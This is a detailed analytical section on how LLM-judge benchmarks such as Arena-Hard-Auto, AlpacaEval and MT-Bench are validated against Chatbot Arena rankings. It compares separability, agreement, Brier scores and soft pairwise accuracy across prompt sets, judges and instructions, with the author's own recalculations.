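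The forecast is calculated without human votes, so it can't account for a judge whose preferences differ from people's. It is therefore not the probability that people will rank Opus higher, although the Brier score treats it as one. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Yi-34B went from 15 points behind GPT-4-0613 to 16 points ahead. With confidence intervals of the usual width, each gap gives a forecast of practically 100%, but in opposite directions, so one of the two forecasts must have a loss of practically 1 for this pair.

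LMSYS described a benchmark as "a forecast for true long-run performance", which is a reasonable account of how developers use one. But the probabilities measure how repeatable the benchmark's ranking is. To find out whether repeatable rankings are also right, we have to compare them with the human ranking.

### As the prompts multiply

With more prompts, the standard errors shrink and every forecast moves towards 0 or 1, unless two models have exactly the same expected score. Each pair then costs either 0 or 1, and the mean is simply the share of pairs in the wrong order. In terms of Kendall's coefficient τ, without ties,

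B → (1 − τ) / 2

So with unlimited prompts the Brier score contains no information beyond Kendall's coefficient. It differs only in its treatment of uncertainty. To show how much this matters, the table below compares the published scores with the scores the same benchmarks would get if they assigned probability 1 to every printed order. The first two rows come from the October 2024 Kendall coefficients of 80.0%, 77.9% and 64.2%. The third row instead assigns every printed order the same probability, equal to the share of pairs that turned out right (own calculations).

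| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Score if certain of every order | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Score with one flat probability | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.147 |
| Published Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The error bars of Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench improve their forecasts. Both benchmarks score clearly better than they would with the same probability for every pair, so they must tend to give lower probabilities to the predictions they get wrong. AlpacaEval's error bars don't seem to help. It scores about the same as it would with 100% for every pair, and somewhat worse than it would with 89% for every pair. The 89% figure relies on hindsight, but a developer could have guessed something like it from earlier models.

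The comparison is weakened because the Kendall coefficients and the Brier scores may refer to slightly different reference rankings. The October revision of the paper changed the Spearman correlations of all three benchmarks but kept the Brier scores from the June version. MT-Bench's Kendall coefficient also looks low, since its Spearman coefficient of 89.9% would normally go with a Kendall coefficient of about 72%. Even with a Kendall coefficient of 72%, its score under certainty would be 0.14, far above 0.09 (own calculation).

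Because of this limit, adding prompts to Arena-Hard-Auto would worsen its Brier score from 0.069 towards 0.10 if its ranking stayed the same. This is odd but intended, because the extra prompts would increase the benchmark's confidence in the order of every pair, including pairs on which the judge and the voters really do disagree.

### Why MT-Bench beats AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval scores much higher than MT-Bench on agreement with confidence but has a worse Brier score (0.11 versus 0.09). The two metrics rank the benchmarks differently because they treat the pairs that MT-Bench leaves undecided in different ways.

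MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs, apparently all in the right order, so those pairs added almost nothing to its Brier score. A score of 0.09 means a total loss of 17.1 over all pairs, so the other 147 must have an average loss of 0.116 each. Forecasting 50% for each of them, as one would with no information, would give an average loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 87% that are right 87% of the time would give about 0.116 (own calculations). MT-Bench's scores therefore give a good deal of information about most of these pairs, even though their intervals overlap. Agreement with confidence does not count this information.

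AlpacaEval shows the opposite pattern. Its total loss is 20.9, and only 32 of its pairs have overlapping intervals. If each of those adds 0.25, together they account for 8.0. The remaining 12.9 corresponds to about 13 pairs that it ordered wrongly with near certainty, at a loss of about 1 each (own calculation). Each of these pairs adds 0.005 to the Brier score. Under agreement with confidence, more than a hundred correctly ordered pairs outweigh them.

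So the better benchmark depends on how someone will use it. A developer who reads only the ranking, or who acts only when two intervals don't overlap, will get more from AlpacaEval. A developer who acts on a 90% chance may do better with MT-Bench, but has to calculate that chance from the bootstrap, because a leaderboard of scores and intervals doesn't show it.

The Brier score is also the easier of the two results to change. A correction fitted on older models that shrinks AlpacaEval's forecasts towards 50% would probably improve its score without any new judgments, but would not change its order of the models.

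### 20,000 human votes scored worse than the judge

LMSYS also calculated this score for human votes. It drew 20,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena battles between the 20 models, fitted a small leaderboard to them and treated it as another benchmark. That leaderboard scored 0.08, compared with 0.07 for Arena-Hard-Auto when rounded to the same precision.

A language model can predict a human ranking better than human votes do, probably in part because 20,000 votes are not many for 190 pairs. If spread evenly, that is about 105 votes per pair. Even with the indirect evidence from other pairs, two models would have to be about 21 Elo points apart to differ significantly at the 5% level, which means people prefer one of them at least 53% of the time (own calculation, for evenly matched models). Many votes also concern easy prompts that both models handle well. When LMSYS compared GPT-4 with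 a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 won more often on the prompts that met more of the seven quality criteria. A verdict on a hard prompt therefore tends to be better evidence of which model is stronger.

The judge did about as well as the voters with a similar number of verdicts. Arena-Hard-Auto needs 1,000 judgments for each of the 19 models other than the baseline, or 19,000 in all, at a cost of $475 (own arithmetic).

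A difference of 0.01 in Brier score equals about two confident errors among 190 pairs, and LMSYS reported a single draw of votes, so another draw could have reversed the result. Repeating the draw a few hundred times would show how much the result varies, and would take only computer time.

The comparison also holds only at this sample size. Errors in a random sample of votes are due to chance, so the sample's score would fall towards 0 with enough votes from the same population. Arena-Hard-Auto's score would not, because adding prompts cannot remove the judge's disagreements with the voters. The result is useful to someone who can afford about 20,000 verdicts, but it doesn't show that the judge is a better guide to human preference than people are.

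### No benchmark was well calibrated

LMSYS plotted each benchmark's forecast for every pair of models against the corresponding probability from a bootstrap of the Arena votes. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both had large clusters of pairs where the two probabilities were both near 0 or both near 1, so they strongly favored the same model. AlpacaEval had more pairs in the two corners where one probability was near 0 and the other near 1, which LMSYS read as overconfidence. MT-Bench's points stretched along the top and bottom edges, where the bootstrap probability was near 0 or 1 but the benchmark's forecast was not, and LMSYS called this underconfidence. None of the three benchmarks followed the diagonal that LMSYS expected of a perfectly calibrated forecast.

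The diagonal is a stricter standard than calibration. Suppose a benchmark forecasts a 70% chance that one model ranks above the other in each of ten pairs, and a million votes settle all ten, seven as forecast and three the other way. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet every point lies off the diagonal, on the top or bottom edge of the plot. With 160 judgments per model, MT-Bench's forecasts should be uncertain for many pairs whose order the votes have settled. To judge whether they were too uncertain, we would need to know how often its 70% forecasts came true, which the plot as LMSYS describes it doesn't show.

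The printed leaderboard allows a rough test of Arena-Hard-Auto's forecasts. The forecast chances of error over all 190 pairs add up to 5.4, so the benchmark should have put about five pairs in the wrong order, but the Kendall coefficient implies that it put 19. If the forecasts were calibrated, the expected Brier score would be 0.019 instead of 0.069. The released code makes the intervals too narrow, but this cannot be the main reason for the excess errors, because even intervals twice as wide would imply only about eight wrongly ordered pairs (own calculations). The rest must come from real differences between the judge and the voters, and from chance in the reference ranking.

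Murphy's terms help show how the forecasts fail. Of the 190 forecasts, 170 give one model a chance above 97.5%, and most of these are practically 100%. The other 20 average 73%. If half of these 20 pairs turned out reversed, about seven of the 170 near-certain pairs must also have been reversed to produce a score of 0.069. Splitting the pairs into these two groups gives the following terms (own reconstruction).

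| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.250 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.188 |
| Calibration (added) | 0.007 |
| Brier score | 0.069 |

The calibration term is small because the gap between a 100% forecast and 96% accuracy shrinks when squared, although it means seven errors where the forecasts implied almost none. Correcting the forecasts would lower the score only to about 0.062. Most of the remaining loss comes from pairs that the benchmark orders wrongly and that its error bars don't flag, which only a better judge or better prompts would fix. These values are rough estimates at best, since the grouping is coarse and one of its numbers is assumed. An exact calculation would need the 190 forecasts and outcomes, which would still have to be grouped, with some risk of fitting noise.

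### Near-ties, shared models and easy pairs

The outcome of every pair is coded 0 or 1, even where the reference ranking is uncertain. Chatbot Arena leaves 27 of the 190 pairs undecided. If voters had no preference in any of them, the best possible forecast would be 50% each time, and these pairs would add 0.036 to the score, about half of Arena-Hard-Auto's total. A benchmark that forecast a winner with 100% confidence in all 27 would add 0.071 to its score on average, give or take 0.014 depending on how the votes fell (own calculations). Most of the 27 are probably not exact ties, so the true effect is smaller.

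The Brier score is proper, so a benchmark gets its best expected score by forecasting the true probabilities. But that expectation is taken over many possible reference rankings, while a validation study uses only one. A benchmark that is overconfident about a near-tie may happen to match that ranking and score better than one that correctly reported doubt. The June version of the paper is unclear about what forecasts are scored against. It says that the score compares them with the "ground truth probability", but then defines the formula with an outcome.

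The pairs are not independent either, because each of the 20 models appears in 19 of them. If a benchmark ranks one model four places too low, with near certainty, it gets four pairs wrong. That adds about 0.021 to its Brier score, which is as large as Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over MT-Bench and slightly more than MT-Bench's lead over AlpacaEval (own arithmetic). The paper gives no error bars for its Brier scores, but removing one model at a time and recalculating would show whether such a lead depends on a single model.

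Easy pairs lower the Brier score, which makes a benchmark look better, just as they raise separability. Adding five models so weak that all the others beat them would add 100 pairs with almost no loss to the average. Arena-Hard-Auto's score would fall from 0.069 to about 0.045 without any improvement in the benchmark (own calculation, leaving out the ten pairs among the new models). Brier scores from different sets of models are therefore not comparable.

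A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and expressing other scores as improvements on that figure can make them easier to read. Arena-Hard-Auto's score is 72% lower, MT-Bench's 64% lower and AlpacaEval's 56% lower (own arithmetic). This doesn't solve the problem of easy pairs, because the 50% forecast scores 0.25 on those too. A stricter baseline would be a simple forecast that already gets the easy pairs right, such as one based on release dates or on an older benchmark. Siegert makes the same point about weather forecasting, where the long-run average is often too weak a baseline and makes a forecast look more valuable than it is.

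### Soft pairwise accuracy

Researchers in machine translation have worked on the same problem for longer. They score translations automatically and need to know which automatic metric ranks translation systems as human raters do. From 2021 the yearly metrics competition at the WMT conference used pairwise accuracy. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, objected that this ignores how sure either side is, and proposed soft pairwise accuracy:

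SPA = mean over pairs of (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

Here pʰ is a p-value for the difference between two systems according to the humans, and pᵐ is the same according to the metric. Each is calculated by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on individual sentences and recording the difference in averages. This is repeated 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable. Rounding both values to 0 or 1 turns the formula back into ordinary pairwise accuracy.

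A metric earns full credit only if its confidence matches that of the human raters. If the raters cannot tell two systems apart, a confident metric gets about half credit whichever system it favors. This addresses the problem with hard labels. Suppose a bootstrap of the votes put GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Large at exactly 50%. Arena-Hard-Auto's forecast of 55% would earn 0.95 out of 1, while a benchmark that forecast 99% would earn 0.51. Under the Brier score, the penalty would be 0.20 or 0.30 for Arena-Hard-Auto and about 0 or 0.98 for the other benchmark, depending on which model the hard label happened to favor (own calculations).

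In tests on WMT data from 2022 and 2023, soft pairwise accuracy gave more stable rankings of metrics when Thompson and colleagues left out some translation systems. It also found more differences between metrics. On English to German in 2022, it gave all 21 metrics distinct scores and found significant differences between 163 pairs, while ordinary pairwise accuracy gave only 11 distinct scores and found significant differences between 108 pairs. The 2024 WMT competition adopted soft pairwise accuracy as its official measure for whole systems, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes both versions as having gained prominence in the field.

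These tests show that the measure is steady and makes fine distinctions, but they can't show that it picks the right metric. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of metrics. A high number of significant differences deserves the same caution here as high separability in a benchmark.

The measure penalizes the absolute difference between the two probabilities rather than its square, so it loses the property that made Brier's score attractive, which is that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities. Suppose the voters are certain about a pair and a benchmark has a 70% chance of being right. The benchmark scores 0.58 on average if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100% (own calculation). It can therefore raise its expected score by overstating its confidence wherever the voters' preference is settled, as it is for most pairs in the 2024 study.

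Squaring the difference would fix this. The loss for a pair would be (P − H)², where H is the bootstrapped probability from the Arena votes, and the honest forecast would again have the lowest average loss. LMSYS already had P and H for every pair, since its calibration plot shows them.

Both versions raise the question of whether a benchmark should be as uncertain as its reference. If the human votes give 80% confidence only because votes are scarce, a benchmark that correctly gives 99% scores 0.81, less than one that gives 80%. The first benchmark's score would rise as more votes came in, even though the benchmark had not changed. The p-values also come from a single test set, so they don't account for how the ranking might change on other kinds of text. The random swapping relies on both systems having translated the same sentences. Chatbot Arena votes concern different prompts for different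 pairs of models, so confidence in the human ranking would need to be estimated with a bootstrap instead.

Another remedy is to let a metric predict ties. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed that common variants of Kendall's coefficient mishandle ties between individual translations and can therefore be gamed in some situations. Their version of pairwise accuracy gives credit for correctly predicted ties, and a calibration step introduces ties into the scores of metrics that never produce any. Applied to chatbots, this measure could give a benchmark credit when its intervals for two models overlap and the voters' intervals do too. That would bring back a threshold, and with it the sudden jumps that affect agreement with confidence.

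## Results across prompt sets, judges and later studies

Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench differ in their prompts, judges and scoring, so comparing them can't show which of these differences affects a metric. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* also reports experiments that change only the prompts or only the judge. In these, separability changes by a few points, while agreement with confidence and the Brier score change a lot.

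### Selected prompts against random ones

LMSYS drew two random sets of 500 prompts from a pool of 75,000 Chatbot Arena queries, without filtering them for quality. GPT-4-Turbo judged the usual 20 models on each set, seeing every prompt once. In the last row of the table, we assume that LMSYS calculated agreement over 165 pairs, as in the main comparison of June 2024 (our reconstruction).

| | Selected prompts | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
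|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement with confidence | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Spearman correlation | 94.7% | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.162 |
| Confident errors | 0–7 | 11–23 | 6–18 |

The first random set separated 142 of the 190 pairs, only 11 fewer than the selected prompts. But its net count of correctly ordered pairs was about 95, compared with 139 for the selected prompts. Losing 11 pairs can't explain a fall of 44, so the random prompts must have put many pairs in the wrong order with confidence. A developer looking only at separability would have concluded that filtering the prompts gains four to six points, and might well have skipped it.

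The Brier score is the least favorable of the three measures here. Forecasting 50% for every pair scores 0.25. The first random set's score was only 14% better than that, compared with 72% for the selected prompts (own arithmetic). The random set's Spearman correlation of 64.7% would normally go with about 73% of pairs in the right order. Someone who knew this and gave every printed order a 73% chance of being right would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than the benchmark did with its own error bars (own calculation).

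The two random sets also differ from each other, by 8.6 points of agreement and 0.053 in Brier score, although only the prompts drawn were different. For comparison, the Brier scores of Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval are 0.041 apart. A well-filtered set of prompts probably varies less from draw to draw than a random one, but nobody seems to have drawn a second set of 500 selected prompts from the same pool. It is therefore hard to say how large a difference in these metrics must be to matter.

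### Why random prompts mislead the judge

Most of the prompts in the pool are easy or vague. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated them against the seven quality criteria, 17.9% met at least six and about half met three or fewer. One of the paper's examples of a prompt that meets none is "Yo, what up my brother", which a strong model can't answer much better than a weak one.

The random sets still separated three quarters of the pairs, so the judge must have had fairly consistent preferences between models on such prompts, and these often differed from the voters' preferences. If the judge had chosen winners by chance, all the scores would have moved towards 50 and many more intervals would have overlapped.

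Easy prompts can still produce a good ranking when people do the judging. LMSYS scored 20,000 human votes, also on unfiltered prompts, as a benchmark, and their Brier score was 0.08. The random sets' poor results therefore seem to come from using this judge on these prompts, though the vote sample was also about twice as large as the 9,500 verdicts behind each random set.

Later judges did much better on unfiltered prompts. Frick and colleagues had several language models judge the same 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on, from 20 models and in more than 121 languages. With Arena-Hard's instructions, GPT-4o reached an agreement of 94.7% and a Brier score of 0.06. This result is hard to compare directly with those from the random sets, because the 20 models were different and there was no single baseline. The judge also saw the same answers that people had voted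 on, which probably helped. The published percentages imply that the reference separates only 132 of the 190 model pairs, so it appears to come from these votes rather than from all of Chatbot Arena. Still, the result suggests that filtering matters less with a better judge and more comparisons.

Frick and colleagues also calculated the metrics separately for hard and easy prompts. By my reconstruction, the reference separates 96 model pairs in each case.

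| Judge | Prompts | Accuracy on votes | Separability | Agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hard | 68.5% | 71.1% | 97.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 68.5% | 52.1% | 81.3% | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hard | 64.7% | 64.2% | 89.6% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Easy | 64.1% | 40.5% | 68.8% | 0.12 |
| Prefers the longer answer | Hard | 59.7% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 0.25 |
| Prefers the longer answer | Easy | 59.2% | 45.8% | 5.2% | 0.40 |

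The first column shows that each judge picks the voter's favourite about equally often on hard and easy prompts, but the rankings built from those verdicts are worse on easy prompts. The drop is largest for the rule that prefers the longer answer. It matches about 60% of individual votes on both sets, but its agreement on model pairs falls from 66.7% on hard prompts to 5.2% on easy ones. One possible reason is that the better models also tend to write more on hard prompts, so a preference for length happens to favour them, while on easy prompts length doesn't indicate which model is better.

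### WildChat and a second annotator

The random-prompt test leaves two concerns unresolved. The prompts and the votes both came from Chatbot Arena, which could make the benchmark look better than it is, and GPT-4-Turbo both chose the prompts and judged the answers. LMSYS tested each concern in a smaller experiment with ten models.

In the first test, LMSYS applied the same filter to 150,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The filter found 185 good topic clusters, and LMSYS took two prompts from each of the best 125. In the second test, Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4-Turbo in choosing prompts from Chatbot Arena, which cuts the cost of rating 200,000 queries from about $500 to $45. The last two columns below show how many pairs are confidently ordered, out of the 44 that the reference separates in the WildChat test and the 43 in the Llama-3-70B test. These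 counts are this report's own reconstruction.

| Prompts | Separability | Agreement | Spearman | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 39 | 0 |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 25 | 9 |
| Arena, selected by GPT-4-Turbo | 88.9% | 88.4% | 96.4% | 38–39 | 0–1 |
| Arena, selected by Llama-3-70B | 84.4% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 37 | 0 |
| Arena, random set 1 | 68.9% | 55.8% | 73.3% | 27 | 3 |
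| Arena, random set 2 | 64.4% | 58.1% | 70.9% | 26–27 | 1–2 |

In the two replications, prompts from another site reproduced the Chatbot Arena ranking nearly as well as Chatbot Arena's own prompts, and a cheaper annotator chose prompts about as good as those GPT-4-Turbo chose. The difference between 88.4% and 86.0% is one pair of models.

The random sets fail in different ways, though. With random WildChat prompts, the benchmark separated most pairs with confidence but ranked a quarter of those wrongly. It made few confident errors here with random Arena prompts, and most of its lost agreement came from the 13 to 16 of the 43 pairs it left undecided. Adding prompts may be enough to settle undecided pairs, but it would only make the WildChat errors more certain.

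### Five judges on the same prompts

The paper also tested different judges on the same Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and answers. The ensemble in the last row combines the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All figures are from June 2024 so that they are comparable.

| Judge | Separability | Agreement | Spearman | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 0.069 |
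| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| Ensemble | 89.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

A developer limited to one judge would have picked GPT-4-Turbo by separability or agreement, and Gemini by Spearman correlation or Brier score. The choice hardly matters, because the 0.005 gap in Brier score is about what one confident error among 190 pairs would add, and GPT-4-Turbo's lead in agreement could come entirely from separating ten more pairs. The ensemble scores best on every measure except the Brier score, where it trails Gemini by a meaningless 0.001.

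The difference between good and bad judges is much larger. Claude's Brier score is 0.106 worse than Gemini's, equivalent to about 20 confident errors (own arithmetic). Claude and Llama are far behind the other three judges on agreement, correlation and Brier score. On separability, however, Claude is ahead of Gemini and Llama is only half a point behind Gemini, so separability would have been nearly useless for choosing a judge.

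The error bars of the two weak judges, Claude and Llama, don't help show which pairs they ordered correctly either. Claude's Spearman correlation suggests that about 79% of its pairs were in the right order. Forecasting 79% for every pair would give a Brier score of 0.168, almost the same as its actual 0.170. For Llama, the same kind of constant forecast would score 0.184, against an actual 0.196. For Gemini, it would score 0.086, against an actual 0.064. Lower scores are better, so Gemini's confidence did carry information about which pairs it had right. The constant-forecast scores are own calculations, with Kendall's coefficient estimated from Spearman's.

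Llama-3-70B did well at choosing prompts but badly at judging answers to them. It is evidently easier to recognise that a question is specific and technical than to tell which of two answers is better.

The ensemble uses twice as many verdicts, and the released code resamples them as if they were independent, so the intervals shrink even where the two judges give the same verdicts. This could also explain the four extra pairs the ensemble separates. It can't explain the ensemble's higher correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on the intervals.

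LMSYS also recommended the ensemble to reduce a judge's bias towards models from its own maker. Compared with the human ranking on hard prompts, GPT-4-Turbo placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places too high and four Anthropic models 1.0 places too low. The ensemble placed the OpenAI models 0.4 places too low and the Anthropic models 0.5 too high. (The paper prints averages of 0.8 and 0.4 for Anthropic, apparently because it divided the totals for four models by five.) The ensemble's average errors are closer to zero, but its individual errors are no smaller overall. Ignoring direction, the errors for the nine models add up to seven places with GPT-4-Turbo and eight with the ensemble (own arithmetic). With so few models, none of this is strong evidence about bias in either direction.

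### Raju and colleagues: four judges and fourteen categories

The pattern also held on new prompts in the benchmark that Raju and colleagues built for law, medicine, finance and several languages. With GPT-4o as the judge, the benchmark separated 38 of the 45 pairs and made no confident errors. Raju and colleagues then tried three other judges.

| Judge | Separability | Agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
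| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 76.8% | 0.062 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.2% | 75.6% | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4% | 66.7% | 0.096 |

The smaller Llama separated as many pairs as GPT-4o but got four of them wrong. Those four errors account for about 4.0 of its total Brier loss of 4.3 over the 45 pairs. GPT-4o got every pair it separated right, so its total loss of 1.9 must come from the seven pairs it left undecided. That is about 0.27 per undecided pair, slightly worse than a coin toss (own calculations).

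The agreement figures in the middle two rows can't be exactly right. Each of these judges separated 37 pairs, so one error would give an agreement of 77.8% and two would give 73.3%, but Raju and colleagues report neither figure. The Spearman correlation of 0.0787 they report for all three judges other than GPT-4o is also inconsistent with the agreement scores, as is their figure for Arena-Hard-Auto. The agreement figures for GPT-4o and the smaller Llama are consistent and look sound.

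Raju and colleagues had to adjust the judge before their evaluation worked. When a prompt asked for a reply in Hungarian, the judge could prefer a long English answer with bulleted lists to a short answer in Hungarian. On programming questions, GPT-4o favoured code with long explanations over better code with short ones. Separability would not have revealed either problem. The researchers added instructions to penalise answers in the wrong language and to put correctness before style.

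They also calculated separability for each of 14 categories, which have about 112 prompts on average. Confidence intervals based on a fourteenth of the prompts should be about 3.7 times as wide. By win rate, the categories still separated between 31 and 35 of the 45 model pairs, compared with 38 for the whole set. Most pairs of these ten models evidently differ enough for about a hundred prompts to separate them.

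Separability fell to between 51% and 67% when the same results were expressed as Elo ratings instead of win rates. A change of scale alone can't cause this, because percentile intervals that don't overlap as win rates against a baseline still don't overlap after any conversion that preserves order. The likely cause is that the win rates were measured from the baseline while the Elo ratings were measured from some other fixed point, whose sampling error widened every interval. Two teams could report quite different separability for identical verdicts, so reports should specify which score a separability figure refers to.

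### Changing the judge's instructions

How well a model judges can also depend on its instructions. Frick and colleagues ran several judges on the 16,038 pairs of answers with both Arena-Hard's and AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Separability | Agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 79.5% | 94.7% | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 74.2% | 85.6% | 0.11 |
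| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | Arena-Hard | 83.2% | 94.7% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | AlpacaEval | 83.2% | 96.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | AlpacaEval | 76.3% | 90.9% | 0.07 |
| Prefers the longer answer | None | 76.3% | 35.6% | 0.33 |

Arena-Hard's instructions helped Claude considerably and made almost no difference to Gemini, so the best instructions depend on the judge. The last two rows are a real-data counterpart to the simulated length judge. A rule based only on length separated 145 pairs, exactly as many as GPT-4o did with AlpacaEval's instructions, but it put at least 20 of them in the wrong order (own calculation).

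Yorke studied the instructions in more detail in October 2026, using the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard version 2.0. Instead of many models she took one pair, GPT-4.1 mini against the baseline o3-mini, and kept their answers fixed. GPT-4.1 judged these answers under eight setups, formed by crossing three choices:

- whether the judge used Arena-Hard's criteria or put accuracy first
- whether it reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label
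- whether or not it was told that the prompts came from coding assistance

She ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, for a total of 17 runs and 17,000 calls, all on one day and with the randomness setting at zero. In an earlier experiment in May, she had also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges. The table shows how far each change moved the 0-to-100 score and how many prompts changed outcome between win, tie and loss.

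| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Prompts with a new outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | 0.5–1.2 | 21.2% |
| Coding description added | 0.5 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Label only, no reasoning | 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 | 35.0% |

The score can stay nearly the same while many verdicts change, because the changes mostly cancel out. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of the baseline. If each change were worth half a win in a random direction, 105 changes would typically move the score by about one point (own calculation), which is roughly how much it moved. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

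This cancellation is reassuring for ranking models, since separability, agreement and the Brier score all depend on totals rather than single verdicts. But the changes of about four points from dropping the reasoning or using Claude are larger than the usual interval of two points either way. Yorke studied only one pair of models, so we can't tell from her data whether such a change would move every model equally, which would preserve the ranking, or move some past others. She also had no human votes and didn't calculate any of the three metrics.

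The label-only judge was by far the most repeatable. A rerun changed the outcome on 2% to 7% of its prompts, compared with 18% to 21% when the judge reasoned first. Much of this repeatability comes from calling more ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts under Arena-Hard's criteria. Choosing a judge by repeatability would favour this setup, whether or not its verdicts are right.

A few prompts allow the judge's verdict to be checked. One asks for a program and supplies three worked examples, and Yorke ran both submissions on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and the baseline's passed all three, but in May the default judge recorded a decisive win for the failing program. When she repeated the same setup in August, the verdict reversed. The working program had also won under the accuracy-first criteria and under both replacement judges. Yorke presents this as a single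 case.

### Noise and leniency in other judge studies

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. One task was to mark 600 question-answer pairs as right or wrong. Design changes rarely affected the judges' accuracy but strongly affected their leniency. A detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1. Leniency matters most when a judge grades one answer at a time. A judge that is lenient toward both answers in a comparison may still choose the right one, though it may call more ties or fewer strong wins, which Arena-Hard-Auto counts three times.

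*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped when judges ran at temperature 1, which allows considerable randomness. It equates this to 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run on a 100-question benchmark and concludes that models up to ten points apart could change places. This overstates the risk for larger gaps, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If both directions are equally likely, the noise would reverse a three-point gap in about a quarter of runs but a ten-point gap in only about 2% (own calculation). The warning is sound for models close together on a leaderboard, where Yorke also found a model moving between 7th and 11th place.

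Grading answers one at a time seems to be noisier than comparing them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the noise floor, the smallest improvement that stands out from the noise, for benchmarks on which a judge awards points. On a scale from 0 to 5, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median improvement reported in published papers was 0.28, below all of these floors, and all 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were below its floor. The study attributes the limit to the scoring method rather than to the use of language models as judges. This fits MT-Bench's low separability in 2024, but MT-Bench also has far fewer prompts than its rivals, so it was impossible to tell from the 2024 figures alone how much of the difference was due to the scoring.

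It also found that judges disagree 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. A second judge from the same family therefore adds less independent evidence than the size of the panel suggests. The ensemble of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini avoided this problem because its judges come from different families.

### Do the metrics predict the results of training?

All the tests so far check a benchmark against a human ranking of existing models. Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's results on these metrics predict the quality of the model it helps to train.

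They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The original Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another of the 16, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. They then trained each copy on its 8,000 pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Since everything else was identical, differences between the nine trained models should be due to the reward models.

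The trained models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, under neutral names and alongside three unmodified Llama models. People cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216 Elo points, each with an interval of about ±10 points. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement.

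Frick and colleagues found that plain accuracy on individual votes best predicted these ratings. Separability and agreement had some predictive value, and Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients had almost none. The middle column below gives the correlation between each metric and the ratings on all prompts, and the last column leaves out the two Athene reward models, which came first and second. Both columns are this report's own calculations from the printed scores. The sign for the Brier score is reversed, so that a positive number always means that better scores went with better ratings.

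| Metric for the reward model | All nine | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Separability | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with confidence | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.05 | −0.62 |

The metrics can fail here, as they did for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Of the nine reward models, it had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ranking (95.5%) and shared the best Brier score (0.07), but it predicted the fewest individual votes (56.6%). The model trained on it scored 1173. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the lowest agreement (61.4%), but the model trained on it scored higher, at 1200. The metrics probably failed for Skywork because training uses its scores on single answers, where errors don't average out.

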